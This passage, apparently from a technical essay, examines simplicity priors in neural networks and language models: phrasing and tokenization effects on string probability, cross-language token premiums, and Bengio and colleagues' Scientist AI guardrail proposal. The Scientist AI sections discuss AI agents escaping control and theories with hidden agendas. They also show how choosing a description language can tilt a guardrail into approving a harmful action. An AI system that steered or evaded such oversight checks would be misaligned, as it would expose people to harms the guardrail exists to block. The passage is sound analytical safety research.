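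Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik are more optimistic that different networks share a standard of simplicity. Their *ease-of-learning invariance thesis* holds that the same meanings are easier to learn for all sufficiently general learners, up to something like the constant in the invariance theorem. They also propose that human languages tend to have single words for the easier meanings.

In a 2019 experiment, neural networks learned the monotone quantifiers "at least 4" and "at most 3" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2", which isn't monotone. Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld extended this in 2025 to a wide range of quantifiers and found that the more monotone ones were generally easier to learn. The order of difficulty was largely the same for LSTMs and transformers. Ease of learning was also a much better predictor of a quantifier's monotonicity than the length of its logical formula.

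Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik concede that the thesis is false without restrictions. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no learner is best for every possible target, and over arbitrary sets of meanings different biases produce different orders. They therefore limit the thesis to "sufficiently natural" sets of meanings and call identifying these sets the central problem of their program. Unless someone can identify such sets without first checking where learners agree, the thesis could be true by definition.

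The comparison with Kolmogorov complexity is also weaker than it looks, because which of two theories is simpler can depend on the choice of universal machine. The thesis requires a stronger form of agreement between machines than the invariance theorem provides.

Results on Boolean functions suggest that such agreement is limited, even between LSTMs and transformers. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained both on inputs with some bits flipped at random. When the task was to report the majority value of five particular bits out of twenty, the median of 300 transformers did better than the best of 300 LSTMs at moderate noise levels. But the transformers usually failed to recover randomly chosen functions of a few bits, especially when a less sensitive function predicted the noisy data best. Peters and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards low sensitivity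 that LSTMs largely lack.

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons, the plain layered networks used in the earlier Boolean experiments. The task was to find which half of the input bits determined a parity. Transformers did better when some labels were wrong, and perceptrons did better when the parity involved more bits. Whether a short, unreliable pattern is easier to learn than a long, reliable one may therefore depend on the architecture. However, the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, which could account for part of the difference. Ease of learning also varied with the training budget. When the number of training steps was fixed, transformers sometimes did worse with more distinct examples.

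A rough common order is still plausible within a family of similar tasks. For instance, both of Paren's architectures had more trouble with longer parities. But agreement between LSTMs and transformers is limited evidence that all general learners share an order, since these two also agreed in Kharitonov and Chaabouni's experiments, where convolutional networks showed the opposite tendency. Repeating the quantifier experiments with convolutional networks, or with sine activations, would be a harder test of a shared order.

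Even a universal ordering of functions by simplicity wouldn't determine a simplicity prior, because a prior also has to specify how many bits separate one function from the next. Mingard and colleagues' networks with σ = 1 and σ = 8 were both biased toward simple functions, but only the bias at σ = 1 was strong enough for the network to generalize well.

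## Language models scoring hypotheses written in ordinary language

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Like any network, it has a built-in bias toward some functions, but people can also use it more directly as a description language, by writing each theory as a sentence and using the probability the model gives that sentence. Librarian, the library-learning system, measured the length of Python programs this way. Ordinary sentences are harder to score because the same theory can be phrased in many ways, and a language model gives each phrasing its own probability.

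### From tokens to bits

Before a model can process text, a *tokenizer* cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the tokens so far. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole sentence s with tokens t₁ to tₙ:

P(s) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁) × P(end | t₁ … tₙ)

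The last factor is the probability that the text stops there. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) includes it in the definition of a language model. Without it, the product would be the total probability of all texts that begin with s. With it, the probabilities of all complete texts add up to 1, so by Kraft's inequality some prefix code encodes s in −log₂ P(s) bits, rounded up. A token with a probability of 1/8, for example, adds 3 bits.

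Each possible phrasing of a theory is one of its code strings in this language. The language also depends on the prompt, since any text placed before a phrasing changes the probabilities of its tokens.

### Eight tokens or fourteen

Suppose each word is one token, each token takes 3 bits, and the end of the text takes none. The hypothesis "Regular exercise lowers blood pressure in older adults" has eight tokens, so it takes 24 bits. "Regular exercise has the effect of lowering blood pressure in adults who are older" makes the same claim, but it has 14 tokens and takes 42 bits. The 18-bit difference makes the first version about 262,000 times as probable as the second.

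A rival hypothesis that takes 11 tokens, or 33 bits, is 9 bits longer than the short version of the exercise hypothesis and 9 bits shorter than the long one, so which theory the prior favors depends only on how the exercise hypothesis is phrased.

Counting three bits for every token is a simplification. Padding such as "the effect of" is easy to predict, so a good model might assign some of those words less than a bit each, making the real gap smaller than 18 bits. The gap would rarely be zero, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1.

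### Phrasings that compete

The probability that a text makes a certain claim, in any wording, is the sum of the probabilities of all the sentences that make it. Solomonoff's prior similarly adds up all the programs that print the same output. If the exercise hypothesis has only two phrasings, summing changes almost nothing, because the long one adds so little. But *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) notes that people can express the same thought in virtually infinite ways. Many small probabilities can add up. Suppose theory 1 has one standard wording that takes 20 bits, while theory 2 has 64 equally good wordings that take 24 bits each. Comparing the best wordings favors theory 1 by 4 bits. The total probability of the 64 wordings corresponds to 18 bits, so comparing the sums favors theory 2 by 2 bits.

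*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in multiple-choice tests. If the right answer is "computer", the model may give much of its probability to "PC", which is equally right but isn't on the list, so a wrong answer can score higher. A follow-up, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), shows that synonyms can't change the winner if all the strings not on the list have less total probability than the gap between the top two answers. With answers at 60% and 30%, for example, the remaining 10% is too small to change the order, but with answers at 40% and 25%, the remaining 35% could reverse it.

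That condition is of little use for scientific hypotheses, because two sentences that take 24 and 33 bits together have less than a ten-millionth of the probability, and nearly everything else the model could write is not on the list.

Rewording a prompt can also move probability between phrasings that mean the same thing. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a medical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" are equivalent. One prompt gives them probabilities of 45% and 15%, while a reworded prompt with the same information gives them 20% and 40%. The total is 60% both times. If "routine follow-up" has 25% under both prompts, the phrase "urgent review" is more probable than "routine follow-up" under the first prompt and less probable under the second.

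Even summing a model's probabilities over every phrasing of a claim gives only the probability that a text makes the claim, which can differ greatly from the probability that the claim is true. For example, a model could well give the false but familiar sentence "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" more probability than a true sentence about the wall's drainage.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, analyze a related mixture. They write a sentence's probability as a sum over the messages someone might want to convey. Each message is weighted by how likely people are to convey it and how likely it is to come out as that sentence, with or without a grammatical error. GPT-2 (2019) gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write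 about several moons.

Hu and colleagues defend the usual remedy of comparing only sentences that differ in one respect. Someone comparing theories could likewise write them in one template, such as "Salt raises blood pressure" and "Licorice raises blood pressure". This controls for sentence length and style, but the rarer word still takes more bits to encode.

### How the tokenizer splits a word

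A vocabulary usually allows several ways to split the same text. The word "hello" could be one token, or "he" followed by "llo", or five single letters. If every piece were in the vocabulary, there would be 16 ways to split it. The tokenizer always picks the same one, so the model is trained only on that split.

Many tokenizers build their vocabulary by *byte-pair encoding*. They start with single characters and repeatedly merge the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. This resembles library learning, with frequent strings of letters in place of frequent fragments of code.

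A perfect model would give "hello" the same total probability whether it was split into one token or two. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) measured how far real models fall short of this. They compared strings on either side of the vocabulary's cutoff, because single-token words are more frequent than other words, which would skew a direct comparison, and retraining a model for every word would take too much compute. If the vocabulary has room for 32,000 merged tokens, the 32,000th string gets a token and the 32,001st doesn't, although the two are about equally common. A sudden drop in probability at the cutoff must therefore come from the tokenizer.

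In a model with 57 million parameters, strings just inside the vocabulary took 11.1 bits on average and strings just outside took 15.3. The gap of about 4.2 bits means having its own token made a string roughly 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the gap was about 1.4 bits, or a factor of 2.7.

More training didn't remove the gap. In an untrained model with this vocabulary, the gap is about 15 bits, because every token takes 15 bits and a split string needs at least two. The gap fell sharply in the first 2,000 training steps, then grew slowly over the remaining 48,000. It was about the same at 340 million parameters as at 850 million, which led Lesci and colleagues to suggest that it may persist. Their models were far smaller than today's leading models, and most of the experiments used only English, so the size of the gap in leading models is unknown.

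A hypothesis that uses five technical terms just outside the vocabulary would lose about 7 bits at the larger model's rate, or odds of roughly 150 to 1. Goodman's theory of entrenchment left the size of this kind of penalty vague. "Green" is common enough to have its own token in most vocabularies, while a tokenizer would probably split "grue". A predicate that people have seldom used therefore needs extra bits under a language model, whether or not it suits the subject.

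Splitting words into tokens also affects how well models perform. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that they generally do better on language tasks when the tokenizer leaves every word in the input whole. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) describes earlier research on artificial sequences in which each symbol depends on the ones before it. On some of these, transformers given single characters learned only the character frequencies, but with a suitable tokenizer, even a model that used only token frequencies came close to the best possible predictions.

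### The same content in different languages

Tokenizers learn their vocabularies from text in which some languages are much more common than others. According to a 2023 study that *Tokenizer Myths* cites, the same content needs up to 15 times as many tokens in some languages as in others. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that Shan, a language of Myanmar, needs 19 times as many tokens as English with the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

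Newer tokenizers have narrowed the gap. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) compared translated sentences using the GPT-4 and GPT-4o tokenizers. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) reports that the GPT-5 models use the same tokenizer as GPT-4o. The table applies the measured ratios to the eight-token hypothesis about exercise, again at 3 bits per token.

| Language and tokenizer | Tokens relative to English | Tokens | Bits |
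|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 8 | 24 |
| Hindi, GPT-4o | 1.57 | 12.6 | 38 |
| Marathi, GPT-4o | 1.82 | 14.6 | 44 |
| Hindi, GPT-4 | 4.78 | 38.2 | 115 |
| Marathi, GPT-4 | 5.04 | 40.3 | 121 |

The bit counts for the translations are probably too high. Once a model has the first piece of a word, the remaining pieces are often easy to guess, so they take fewer than 3 bits each.

If a translation did multiply every description length by the same factor, it would also multiply the differences between theories. The 9-bit gap between the exercise hypothesis and its 33-bit rival would become 14 bits in Hindi with GPT-4o's tokenizer and 43 bits with GPT-4's. Someone scoring theories in Hindi would favor the shorter theory more strongly than someone scoring them in English, and would need more data to accept the longer one.

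For a model that has learned nothing, the number of bits in a sentence depends only on the vocabulary size and the token count. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so each token takes 16.6 bits. GPT-4o's has about 200,000, so each takes 17.6 bits. Doubling the vocabulary raises the English sentence from 133 to 141 bits and cuts the Hindi one from 635 to 221. Similarly, adding an operator in symbolic regression increases the bits per symbol but can reduce the number of symbols an expression needs.

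In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), every non-English language needed more tokens than English with every tokenizer tested. Bengali needed 1.56 times as many with GPT-4o's tokenizer and about 4.5 times as many with those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The gap depends on more than the script, since Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet, had the highest ratio with GPT-4o's tokenizer. Within English, *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that African American English texts needed slightly more tokens per word than standard American ones, while Indian and Singaporean English texts tended to need fewer tokens than matched standard American texts.

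*Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) reports that giving the tokenizer matching texts in each language reduces the differences only slightly.

A low token count can also be misleading. The tokenizer of BERT, an older multilingual model, encoded Shan in less than half as many tokens as English. *Inherited Weights* (2026) warns that some tokenizers replace whole stretches of an unfamiliar script with a single "unknown" token, which may explain the low count for Shan. Such a tokenizer can give two opposite hypotheses the same code.

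### What each correction costs

The simplest way to correct for phrasing and tokenization is to divide the number of bits by the number of tokens. Both versions of the exercise hypothesis then score 3 bits per token, and the 18-bit gap disappears. But the scores no longer correspond to probabilities. An average of 3 bits gives a weight of 1/8, so any nine sentences with that average have a total weight above 1. Averaging can also give a hypothesis a better (lower) score for claiming more. Adding "and in younger adults" makes the hypothesis riskier, but if the four extra words take only 1 bit each, the average falls from 3 bits to 28/12, or about 2.3.

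Holtzman and colleagues instead adjust each answer's score for how probable the answer is in that kind of task when the prompt leaves out the particular question. In bits, this means subtracting the answer's length under that baseline prompt. Suppose the two versions of the hypothesis take 24 and 42 bits after a neutral prompt, and 18 and 36 bits after a summary of the evidence. Each takes 6 fewer bits after the evidence, so they score the same.

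For choosing between theories, this correction removes too much. If the model's probabilities obey Bayes's rule, then

log₂ [P(h | E) / P(h)] = log₂ [P(E | h) / P(E)]

where h is the hypothesis and E is the evidence. The right side measures only how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence, so subtracting the baseline removes the prior along with the effect of phrasing. That is reasonable for a multiple-choice test, but someone who wants a simplicity prior has to get it from somewhere else. The score isn't a probability either, since a gain of 6 bits corresponds to a factor of 64. It also needs a second run of the model, and someone has to choose the neutral prompt.

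Adding up the probabilities of all the ways to split a sentence into tokens gives a proper probability for the text. A 20-character phrase can have up to 524,288 splits, so the sum usually has to be approximated. *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (2026) describes one method for single words, which is to have the model generate many texts and count how often the word appears. This would be impractical for whole hypotheses, because a sentence that takes 24 bits appears about once in 17 million texts. More efficient approximations exist, but summing probably adds little, because the model saw only one split of each string in training, and summing can't undo the tokenizer's effect on what the model learned.

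Converting the model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next *byte*, the unit in which computers store text, also keeps them proper. *Tokenizer Myths* cites a 2025 method for doing this conversion exactly. The method solves a problem that can occur when a prompt ends in the middle of what would normally be one token. For example, if "hypertension" was always a single token in a model's training data, the model may give "tension" too little probability after a prompt that ends in "hyper". *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) found that this happens often in languages that don't put spaces between words, and makes the model's continuations significantly worse.

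Conversion gives a sentence the same total bits as an exact sum over all the ways of splitting it into tokens, so the longer phrasing is still less probable. Dividing the total by the number of bytes makes models with different tokenizers easier to compare, but the result is another average. It also isn't neutral between languages, because the standard encoding uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Hindi character.

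The remaining option is to ask the model whether the statement is true and use the probability of "yes". The answer is the same length however long the statement is, so the 18-bit gap should mostly disappear, though the model may still answer differently when the wording changes. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" are consistent within each question, but they may not be consistent across questions. Three rival explanations could get 60%, 50% and 40%, which add up to 150%.

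Asking a model a question also tests whether it can interpret the question. Hu and colleagues point out that a model that had never seen the word "grammatical" could have learned grammar perfectly and still be unable to say which sentences are grammatical. They report that asking systematically underestimates what models have learned about grammar. The Scientist AI proposal would address the difference between truth and text during training, by having a model predict whether statements are true instead of what people will write.

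| Correction | Effect on the 18-bit gap | Still a proper probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by number of tokens | Removes it | No |
| Subtract a baseline | Removes it, along with the prior | No |
| Sum over token splits | Leaves most of it | Yes, for texts |
| Convert to bytes | Leaves most of it | Yes, for texts |
| Sum over phrasings | Removes it | Yes, for claims, if no phrasing counts twice |
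| Ask whether it is true | Removes most of it | Only for the answers to one question |

Dixon's method adds up the probabilities of different phrases that express the same state of the world. Someone must first list the possible states and the phrases for each, and phrases that match none of them go into a separate category. The method then adjusts the totals using cases for which the right probabilities are known. In the medical example, a 60% total for urgent phrases might become a 51% probability that the case is urgent. In tests with two language models, these estimates were better than the percentages the models gave when asked for a number. Rewording the prompt changed the estimates little, though the order of the evidence still affected them. The method suits a short list of diagnoses, but nobody can list every way to state an open-ended scientific theory.

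### Simple content and short text

A model could prefer short sentences without preferring simple theories. Lewis's sentence "everything is F" is very short, but the theory it states can be arbitrarily complicated. A test for a preference for simple theories therefore needs a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on wording.

*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tests models on problems that each describe a small invented world, in which some kinds of thing are subtypes of others, and leave out some of the facts. The model is given observations and must propose hypotheses that explain them. Most of the kinds have made-up names such as "wumpus", so the model can't rely on what it knows about real animals.

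In one example of the scoring, the best explanation of a set of observations has three hypotheses: Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy, and all rodents are mammals. Each is used three times to explain the observations, so the average is 3 uses per hypothesis. Another answer keeps the first two hypotheses but replaces the third with separate claims that all rats are mammals, all squirrels are mammals, and all cats are hairy. It also explains all the observations, but its five hypotheses are used 10 times, an average of 2. Its quality score is its average divided by the best explanation's average, which is 2/3, or 0.67.

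Wordier hypotheses would not change the score. The score still depends on a vocabulary, though, because "all rodents are mammals" counts as one hypothesis only if the invented world has a word for rodents.

Sun and Saparov tested seven models. With one missing fact and one level of subtypes, all of them gave the simplest explanation more than 80% of the time. With several missing facts, most models fell from above 80% to below 50% when the number of levels rose from one to two. The models explained all the observations more often than they found the simplest explanation. This was true even of the two strongest, o3 and GPT-5.4, which at the lower levels explained the observations almost every time but found the simplest explanation noticeably less often.

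The first version of the paper, from September 2025, was titled *Language Models Do Not Follow Occam's Razor*. The current version, which includes GPT-5.4, rephrases the title as a question. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the gap may be smaller now. Sun and Saparov also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on similar problems. After training, it found the simplest explanation more often, by 11 percentage points on the easiest problems and 1.5 on the hardest.

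A preference for short text can't easily explain these failures. In the animal example, the best answer has 12 words and the worse one has 20, so a model that minimized length would have done better. One common error does fit a preference for short sentences. Models sometimes repeated an observation, such as "Amy is cute", as a hypothesis. That sentence is shorter than "All cats are cute", but it explains only one observation, so a model that relies on such sentences needs one for every observation.

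A third preference, for narrow hypotheses, is easy to mistake for a preference for simple ones. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used the *number game*, in which a player sees a few numbers between 1 and 100 and judges which others belong to the same set. If the examples are 2 and 8, the set could be the 50 even numbers or the six powers of two from 2 to 64. If someone picked the examples at random from the set, each had a probability of 1/50 under the first hypothesis and 1/6 under the second. Each example therefore favors powers of two by about 3.1 bits, and the two together favor them by about 69 to 1.

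This advantage comes from the likelihood, so it doesn't depend on the wording of the hypotheses. Data can also quickly cancel a difference in wording. If a clumsy description of powers of two took 18 bits more than "even numbers", six examples would make up for it.

Bazigaran and Sohn compared people and language models with a Bayesian model that includes this effect. The Bayesian model matched people better than it matched the language models. People switched between mathematical rules and simple closeness, such as "numbers around 25", and could generalize from a single example. The language models relied more on mathematical rules and needed more examples. A preference for short text wouldn't obviously produce this difference in favored hypotheses, since "numbers around 25" is as short as many mathematical rules.

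Some researchers deliberately use text length as a prior. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) models how people learn new categories. A language model proposes hypotheses, each with a description in ordinary language and a Python program. Hypotheses with shorter descriptions get a higher prior, and running the program shows how well the hypothesis fits the examples. This prior is a reasonable guess about human learners, who may well prefer ideas that are easy to put into words. But it has the same weakness as any other score based on phrasing when used to judge which hypothesis is true.

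A language model can also propose theories that a calculation then scores. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) compared the two ways of choosing among families of mathematical models. A language model picked the right family 79.3% of the time. Choosing the family with the highest *evidence*, the probability it gives to the data when averaged over its possible parameter values, raised this to 84.8%. A flexible family spreads its probability over many possible outcomes, so the evidence penalizes flexibility no matter how the family is described.

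The wording of a hypothesis can affect its probability by determining whether it stays on the list of candidates. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a language model playing a guessing game first lists up to 50 animals. To filter out bad responses, the researchers discard any candidate longer than 30 characters. "Queen Alexandra's birdwing" has 26 characters and stays on the list, but "Queen Alexandra's birdwing butterfly" has 36, so the same insect gets a probability of zero under that name.

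## Scientist AI: a proposed world model with a description-length prior

Scientist AI is a proposed AI system that would use a simplicity prior over theories of the world to answer questions and estimate risks. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents, which act in the world to achieve goals, could escape human control. They want a system that explains the world without goals of its own. It could help scientists with research and serve as a *guardrail*, a check that blocks another AI's proposed action if the action is too likely to cause harm.

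### Weighing theories and averaging their predictions

The design has two parts. The *world model* generates theories that explain the data and weights each one by its posterior probability. The *inference machine* is a neural network that answers questions by approximating the weighted average of the theories' predictions.

Averaging over theories guards against overconfidence. If two theories explain the data equally well but only one predicts that an action is harmful, ordinary training can produce a network that follows the other theory and misses the harm. An average over both theories still includes the prediction of harm.

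Bengio and colleagues define a prior that falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to express a theory "in some chosen language". They call the choice of that language "an important question" and leave it open. They also leave open whether the Bayesian approach is neutral enough about the choice of theories.

Two of the arguments for Scientist AI rely on description length. One is that a world model needs less real-world data than a network trained directly on questions and answers, because a theory can be short even when its consequences are hard to work out. For example, the rules of Go fit on one page of code, but playing Go well takes a large neural network. By this argument, the amount of data needed depends on the length of the leading theories, so a language that makes the true theory longer also increases the data needed to learn it.

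The other argument concerns theories with hidden agendas, which fit the data but also contain an agent with goals. Ten extra bits of instructions for the agent would make such a theory 1,024 times less probable. This argument is fairly robust if the agenda is an unnecessary addition to a complete theory, like the angels added to electromagnetism, because a program can delete the addition in a few bits. It is weaker if the agenda helps explain the data, much of which would be human writing. English has short words for wanting, planning and deceiving that a program might have to define at length, so the penalty could be much smaller in English than in code.

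### A risk estimate that depends on the language

Suppose an AI agent asks to change the settings of a chemical plant, and two theories fit all the existing data equally well. Theory 1 gives the change a 90% chance of causing harm, and theory 2 gives it a 1% chance. If w is the posterior probability of theory 1, the averaged estimate is

P(harm) = 0.90 × w + 0.01 × (1 − w)

Because the theories fit equally well, w depends only on their description lengths. A 7-bit difference gives the shorter theory odds of 128 to 1. The last column of the table shows what a guardrail would do if it blocked any action with an estimated risk of 5% or more.

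| Shorter theory | Probability of theory 1 | Estimated chance of harm | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 45.5% | Blocks |
| Theory 2, by 7 bits | 0.8% | 1.7% | Allows |
| Theory 1, by 7 bits | 99.2% | 89.3% | Blocks |

A shift of about 4.4 bits towards theory 2 is enough to get the action past this guardrail, which is small compared with the 20.4 bits that came from changing a few logical operators.

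With a 7-bit tilt, averaging gives almost the same answer as picking the shorter theory, which is 1% or 90% depending on which theory the language makes shorter. Averaging therefore prevents overconfidence only when the language leaves both theories with substantial weight.

Leaving a theory out has the same effect as making it infinitely long. If the world model never generates theory 1, the estimate is 1%. Bengio and colleagues compare searching for good theories to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, and accept that a network may miss some theories. They suggest at least giving the system all the theories that human scientists have proposed.

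### One correct probability for each query

Bengio and colleagues consider it critical that each query have only one valid probability. If several answers were equally correct, the network's choice among them could serve a hidden goal and influence events, for example through a self-fulfilling prediction. They identify one exception, which is a question that assumes something with zero probability. The formula for the answer then divides zero by zero, so any answer would satisfy it. A guardrail should reject such questions.

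For all other questions, fixing the prior makes the answer unique, because Bayes's rule determines the weights from the prior and the data, and the weights determine the average. But the correct answer to the question about the chemical plant is 45.5%, 1.7% or 89.3%, depending on which of three languages defines the prior. More computing power doesn't resolve this, because it only brings the network closer to the correct answer for its own language, so even a perfectly trained network could report 1.7%.

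If the designers fix the description language before training, the network still has only one correct answer available, which is the main reason Bengio and colleagues want uniqueness. But the designers choose the language, and a designer who wanted a particular action approved could pick one that leads to its approval.

### The 2026 version

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the proposal into a more formal argument. The main component is now the *Predictor*, a neural network that estimates the probability that one statement is true given others. *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account from LawZero, the research organization where Bengio works, gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor might return 0.05.

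The training data separate facts from claims. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven results count as facts. Almost everything else is recorded as a claim someone made, with its source and date. For example, a Flat Earth Society page includes the claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The dataset would record only that this claim appears on the page, and the Predictor would have to estimate whether it is true.

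The theories are causal models, which are programs that use each statement's causes and some random noise to compute whether it is true. The prior must give every causal model a positive probability. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues offer "a description-length-biased prior over causal models" as an example of a broad and neutral prior. They allow models of any length, written in ordinary language, mathematics and code, and give longer ones exponentially less weight.

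They don't explain how to measure the length of a model written partly in English and partly in code, or which primitives the language should have. They also don't return to the 2025 paper's open question about choosing the language. They answer objections about contested claims, hidden goals, limited data and computing power, and predictions that affect what they predict, but none about the language of the prior.

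They say clearly, however, that their conclusions depend on the prior. They describe the correct answer to a query as unique given the prior and the data, and accept that a bad prior can make an honest Predictor wrong. A neutral prior is one of the four ingredients of their safety case, and they don't address the possibility of someone engineering the prior to cause harm.

The guardrail now compares the chance of harm from releasing an answer with the chance of harm from withholding it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. Releasing the answer has a 30% chance of causing harm, so the system makes no prediction.

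The main safety theorem gives an upper bound on the chance that training produces a *dangerous* Predictor, one that would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount even with its guardrail. The bound is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those with similar errors, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that this bound is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers.

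But the theorem measures harm by the posterior, which depends on the language. Suppose the chemical plant has a 1% chance of harm if the system withholds approval, whichever theory is true. With theories of equal length, approval raises the log-odds of harm by 6.4 bits. With a 7-bit tilt towards theory 2, it raises them by 0.8 bits. If the set amount is one bit, a Predictor that approves the change under the tilted prior doesn't count as dangerous, even if theory 1 is true. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their safety result is relative to the posterior, and that whether the posterior reflects the real hazards is a separate question.

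### Predicting truth instead of wording

A Predictor that worked as intended would give a long and a short phrasing of a claim the same probability, because both are true in the same circumstances. The 18-bit gap between the two versions of the exercise hypothesis would disappear. Familiar falsehoods would also lose their advantage, because the Predictor would distinguish "people often say that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon" from "the Great Wall is visible from the Moon". Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor understands meaning in this way, and suggest testing whether paraphrases and translations get consistent answers.

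Description length still matters for the theories behind the answers. The probability that exercise lowers blood pressure is the total probability of the causal models in which it does, and the prior for those models depends on their lengths. One causal model can correspond to several programs, and models that differ in form can make the same predictions. For example, one model might derive a mass in pounds from the mass in kilograms, while another does the reverse. Each version has its own prior probability, so a theory with many short versions gets extra weight, as a claim with many phrasings does in a language model.

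Some of the 2026 paper's arguments about length are less sensitive to the choice of language. Bengio and colleagues expect the leading models to include facts about the world, because one fact can explain many separate reports. Suppose a fact takes 200 bits to describe and saves 2 bits on each report it explains. Including it shortens the total description once it explains more than 100 reports. In a language where the fact takes 250 bits, the threshold is 125 reports.

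Their argument about meaning is more vulnerable. They expect that if the network gave a statement a deviant meaning, it would add to the description length and compress the data less well. But in a language where "grue" is a primitive, "green" has the longer definition. Human writing might not settle which meaning "green" has, because past uses of the word fit both.

The design also requires every future event to follow a causal mechanism that already governs some past event. This rules out a law that applies only from 2030 onwards. It doesn't obviously rule out a mechanism that takes the date as an input and gives different results after 2030, because the mechanism itself never changes.

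### When further data would correct the estimate

If the two theories about the chemical plant disagree about measurements that people can safely repeat, data will soon correct a 7-bit tilt in the prior. If each observation provides half a bit of evidence against the tilt, 14 observations are enough to cancel it.

Evidence is harder to get if the theories disagree only about the proposed change. A trial that causes harm favors theory 1 by log₂(0.90/0.01), or 6.5 bits, and a trial that causes none favors theory 2 by 3.3 bits. Someone whose estimate of the probability of harm starts at 1.7% would raise it to 38% after one harmful trial, but that correction comes too late if the harm is an irreversible catastrophe.

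Someone whose estimate starts at 89.3% would lower it to 11% after three harmless trials. But a guardrail that blocks the change also prevents the trials, just as an AIXI agent with a dogmatic prior never tries the actions that would prove its prior wrong. A simulation or a small-scale test could provide the missing evidence, if both theories make predictions about the result.

Observations can correct the odds between two theories unless the theories are observationally equivalent, and theories that disagree about the chance of an observable harm aren't equivalent. But the designers might define harm by something nobody can observe directly, such as the intentions, thoughts and beliefs that Bengio and colleagues give as examples. Suppose harm means an AI forming an intention to deceive, and two theories disagree about that intention but predict exactly the same behavior. The estimated risk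 would then always depend on the choice of description language.

### Several languages and worst cases

One remedy is to calculate the estimate in several languages and report every result. For the chemical plant, the estimates would range from 1.7% to 89.3%, so the user would see that the data haven't settled the question. A mixture of the languages would produce a single number and hide the disagreement. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues cite work on imprecise probabilities, which represent uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of one.

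A narrow range would be more reassuring, and the evidence needed to get one depends on how far the languages on the list can tilt the odds. Suppose theory 2 is true and each observation favors it by half a bit. If the languages can tilt the odds toward theory 1 by up to 7 bits, it takes 27 observations to bring the estimate below 2% in all of them. A tilt of up to 30 bits takes 73 observations, and one of up to 300 bits takes 613. The calculation still requires someone to decide which languages belong on the list.

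A stricter remedy is to block an action if any plausible prior puts its risk above the threshold. The 2025 guardrail already treats safety rules this way, raising a warning if an action would be harmful under any reasonable interpretation of them. Treating description languages the same way would block the change at the chemical plant.

The difficulty is deciding which priors are plausible. For almost any action, someone can invent a theory in which it causes a catastrophe and a language in which that theory is short. Without a limit on the languages, the guardrail would block almost every action. Blocking can itself be risky. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that their thresholds assume withholding an answer is the cautious option, and that cases where withholding carries its own risk need a separate analysis.

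*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), an earlier paper by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, looks for the worst plausible theory instead of the worst plausible prior. If the true theory is among the candidates, there is at least a 99% chance that its posterior probability never falls below a hundredth of its prior. A guardrail can therefore consider every theory above that floor and use the highest risk that any of them predicts. In the plant example, theory 1 has a posterior probability of 0.8% even when the language favors theory 2 by 7 bits. With a floor of 0.1%, the guardrail would use the 90% risk that theory 1 predicts.

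This makes the estimate less sensitive to the language, but the right floor depends on the true theory's prior probability, which nobody knows. In a language that makes the true theory 7 bits longer, the floor has to be 128 times lower, and up to 128 times as many theories could be above it. The more theories the guardrail checks, the more likely one of them is to predict harm.

### Experiments that separate the theories

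The best remedy, when one is available, is an experiment for which the theories predict different results. The 2025 design includes a network that proposes experiments, favoring those with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the theories. A guardrail would screen out dangerous experiments, and people would run or simulate the rest.

However, the language can also affect which experiments seem worthwhile. If two theories are equally probable, an experiment certain to reveal the true one provides 1 bit of information. If the language favors one theory by 128 to 1, the same experiment is expected to provide only 0.07 bits, so the system may choose a different experiment even though this one would correct the language's bias. Treating the leading theories as equally probable when choosing experiments would avoid this.

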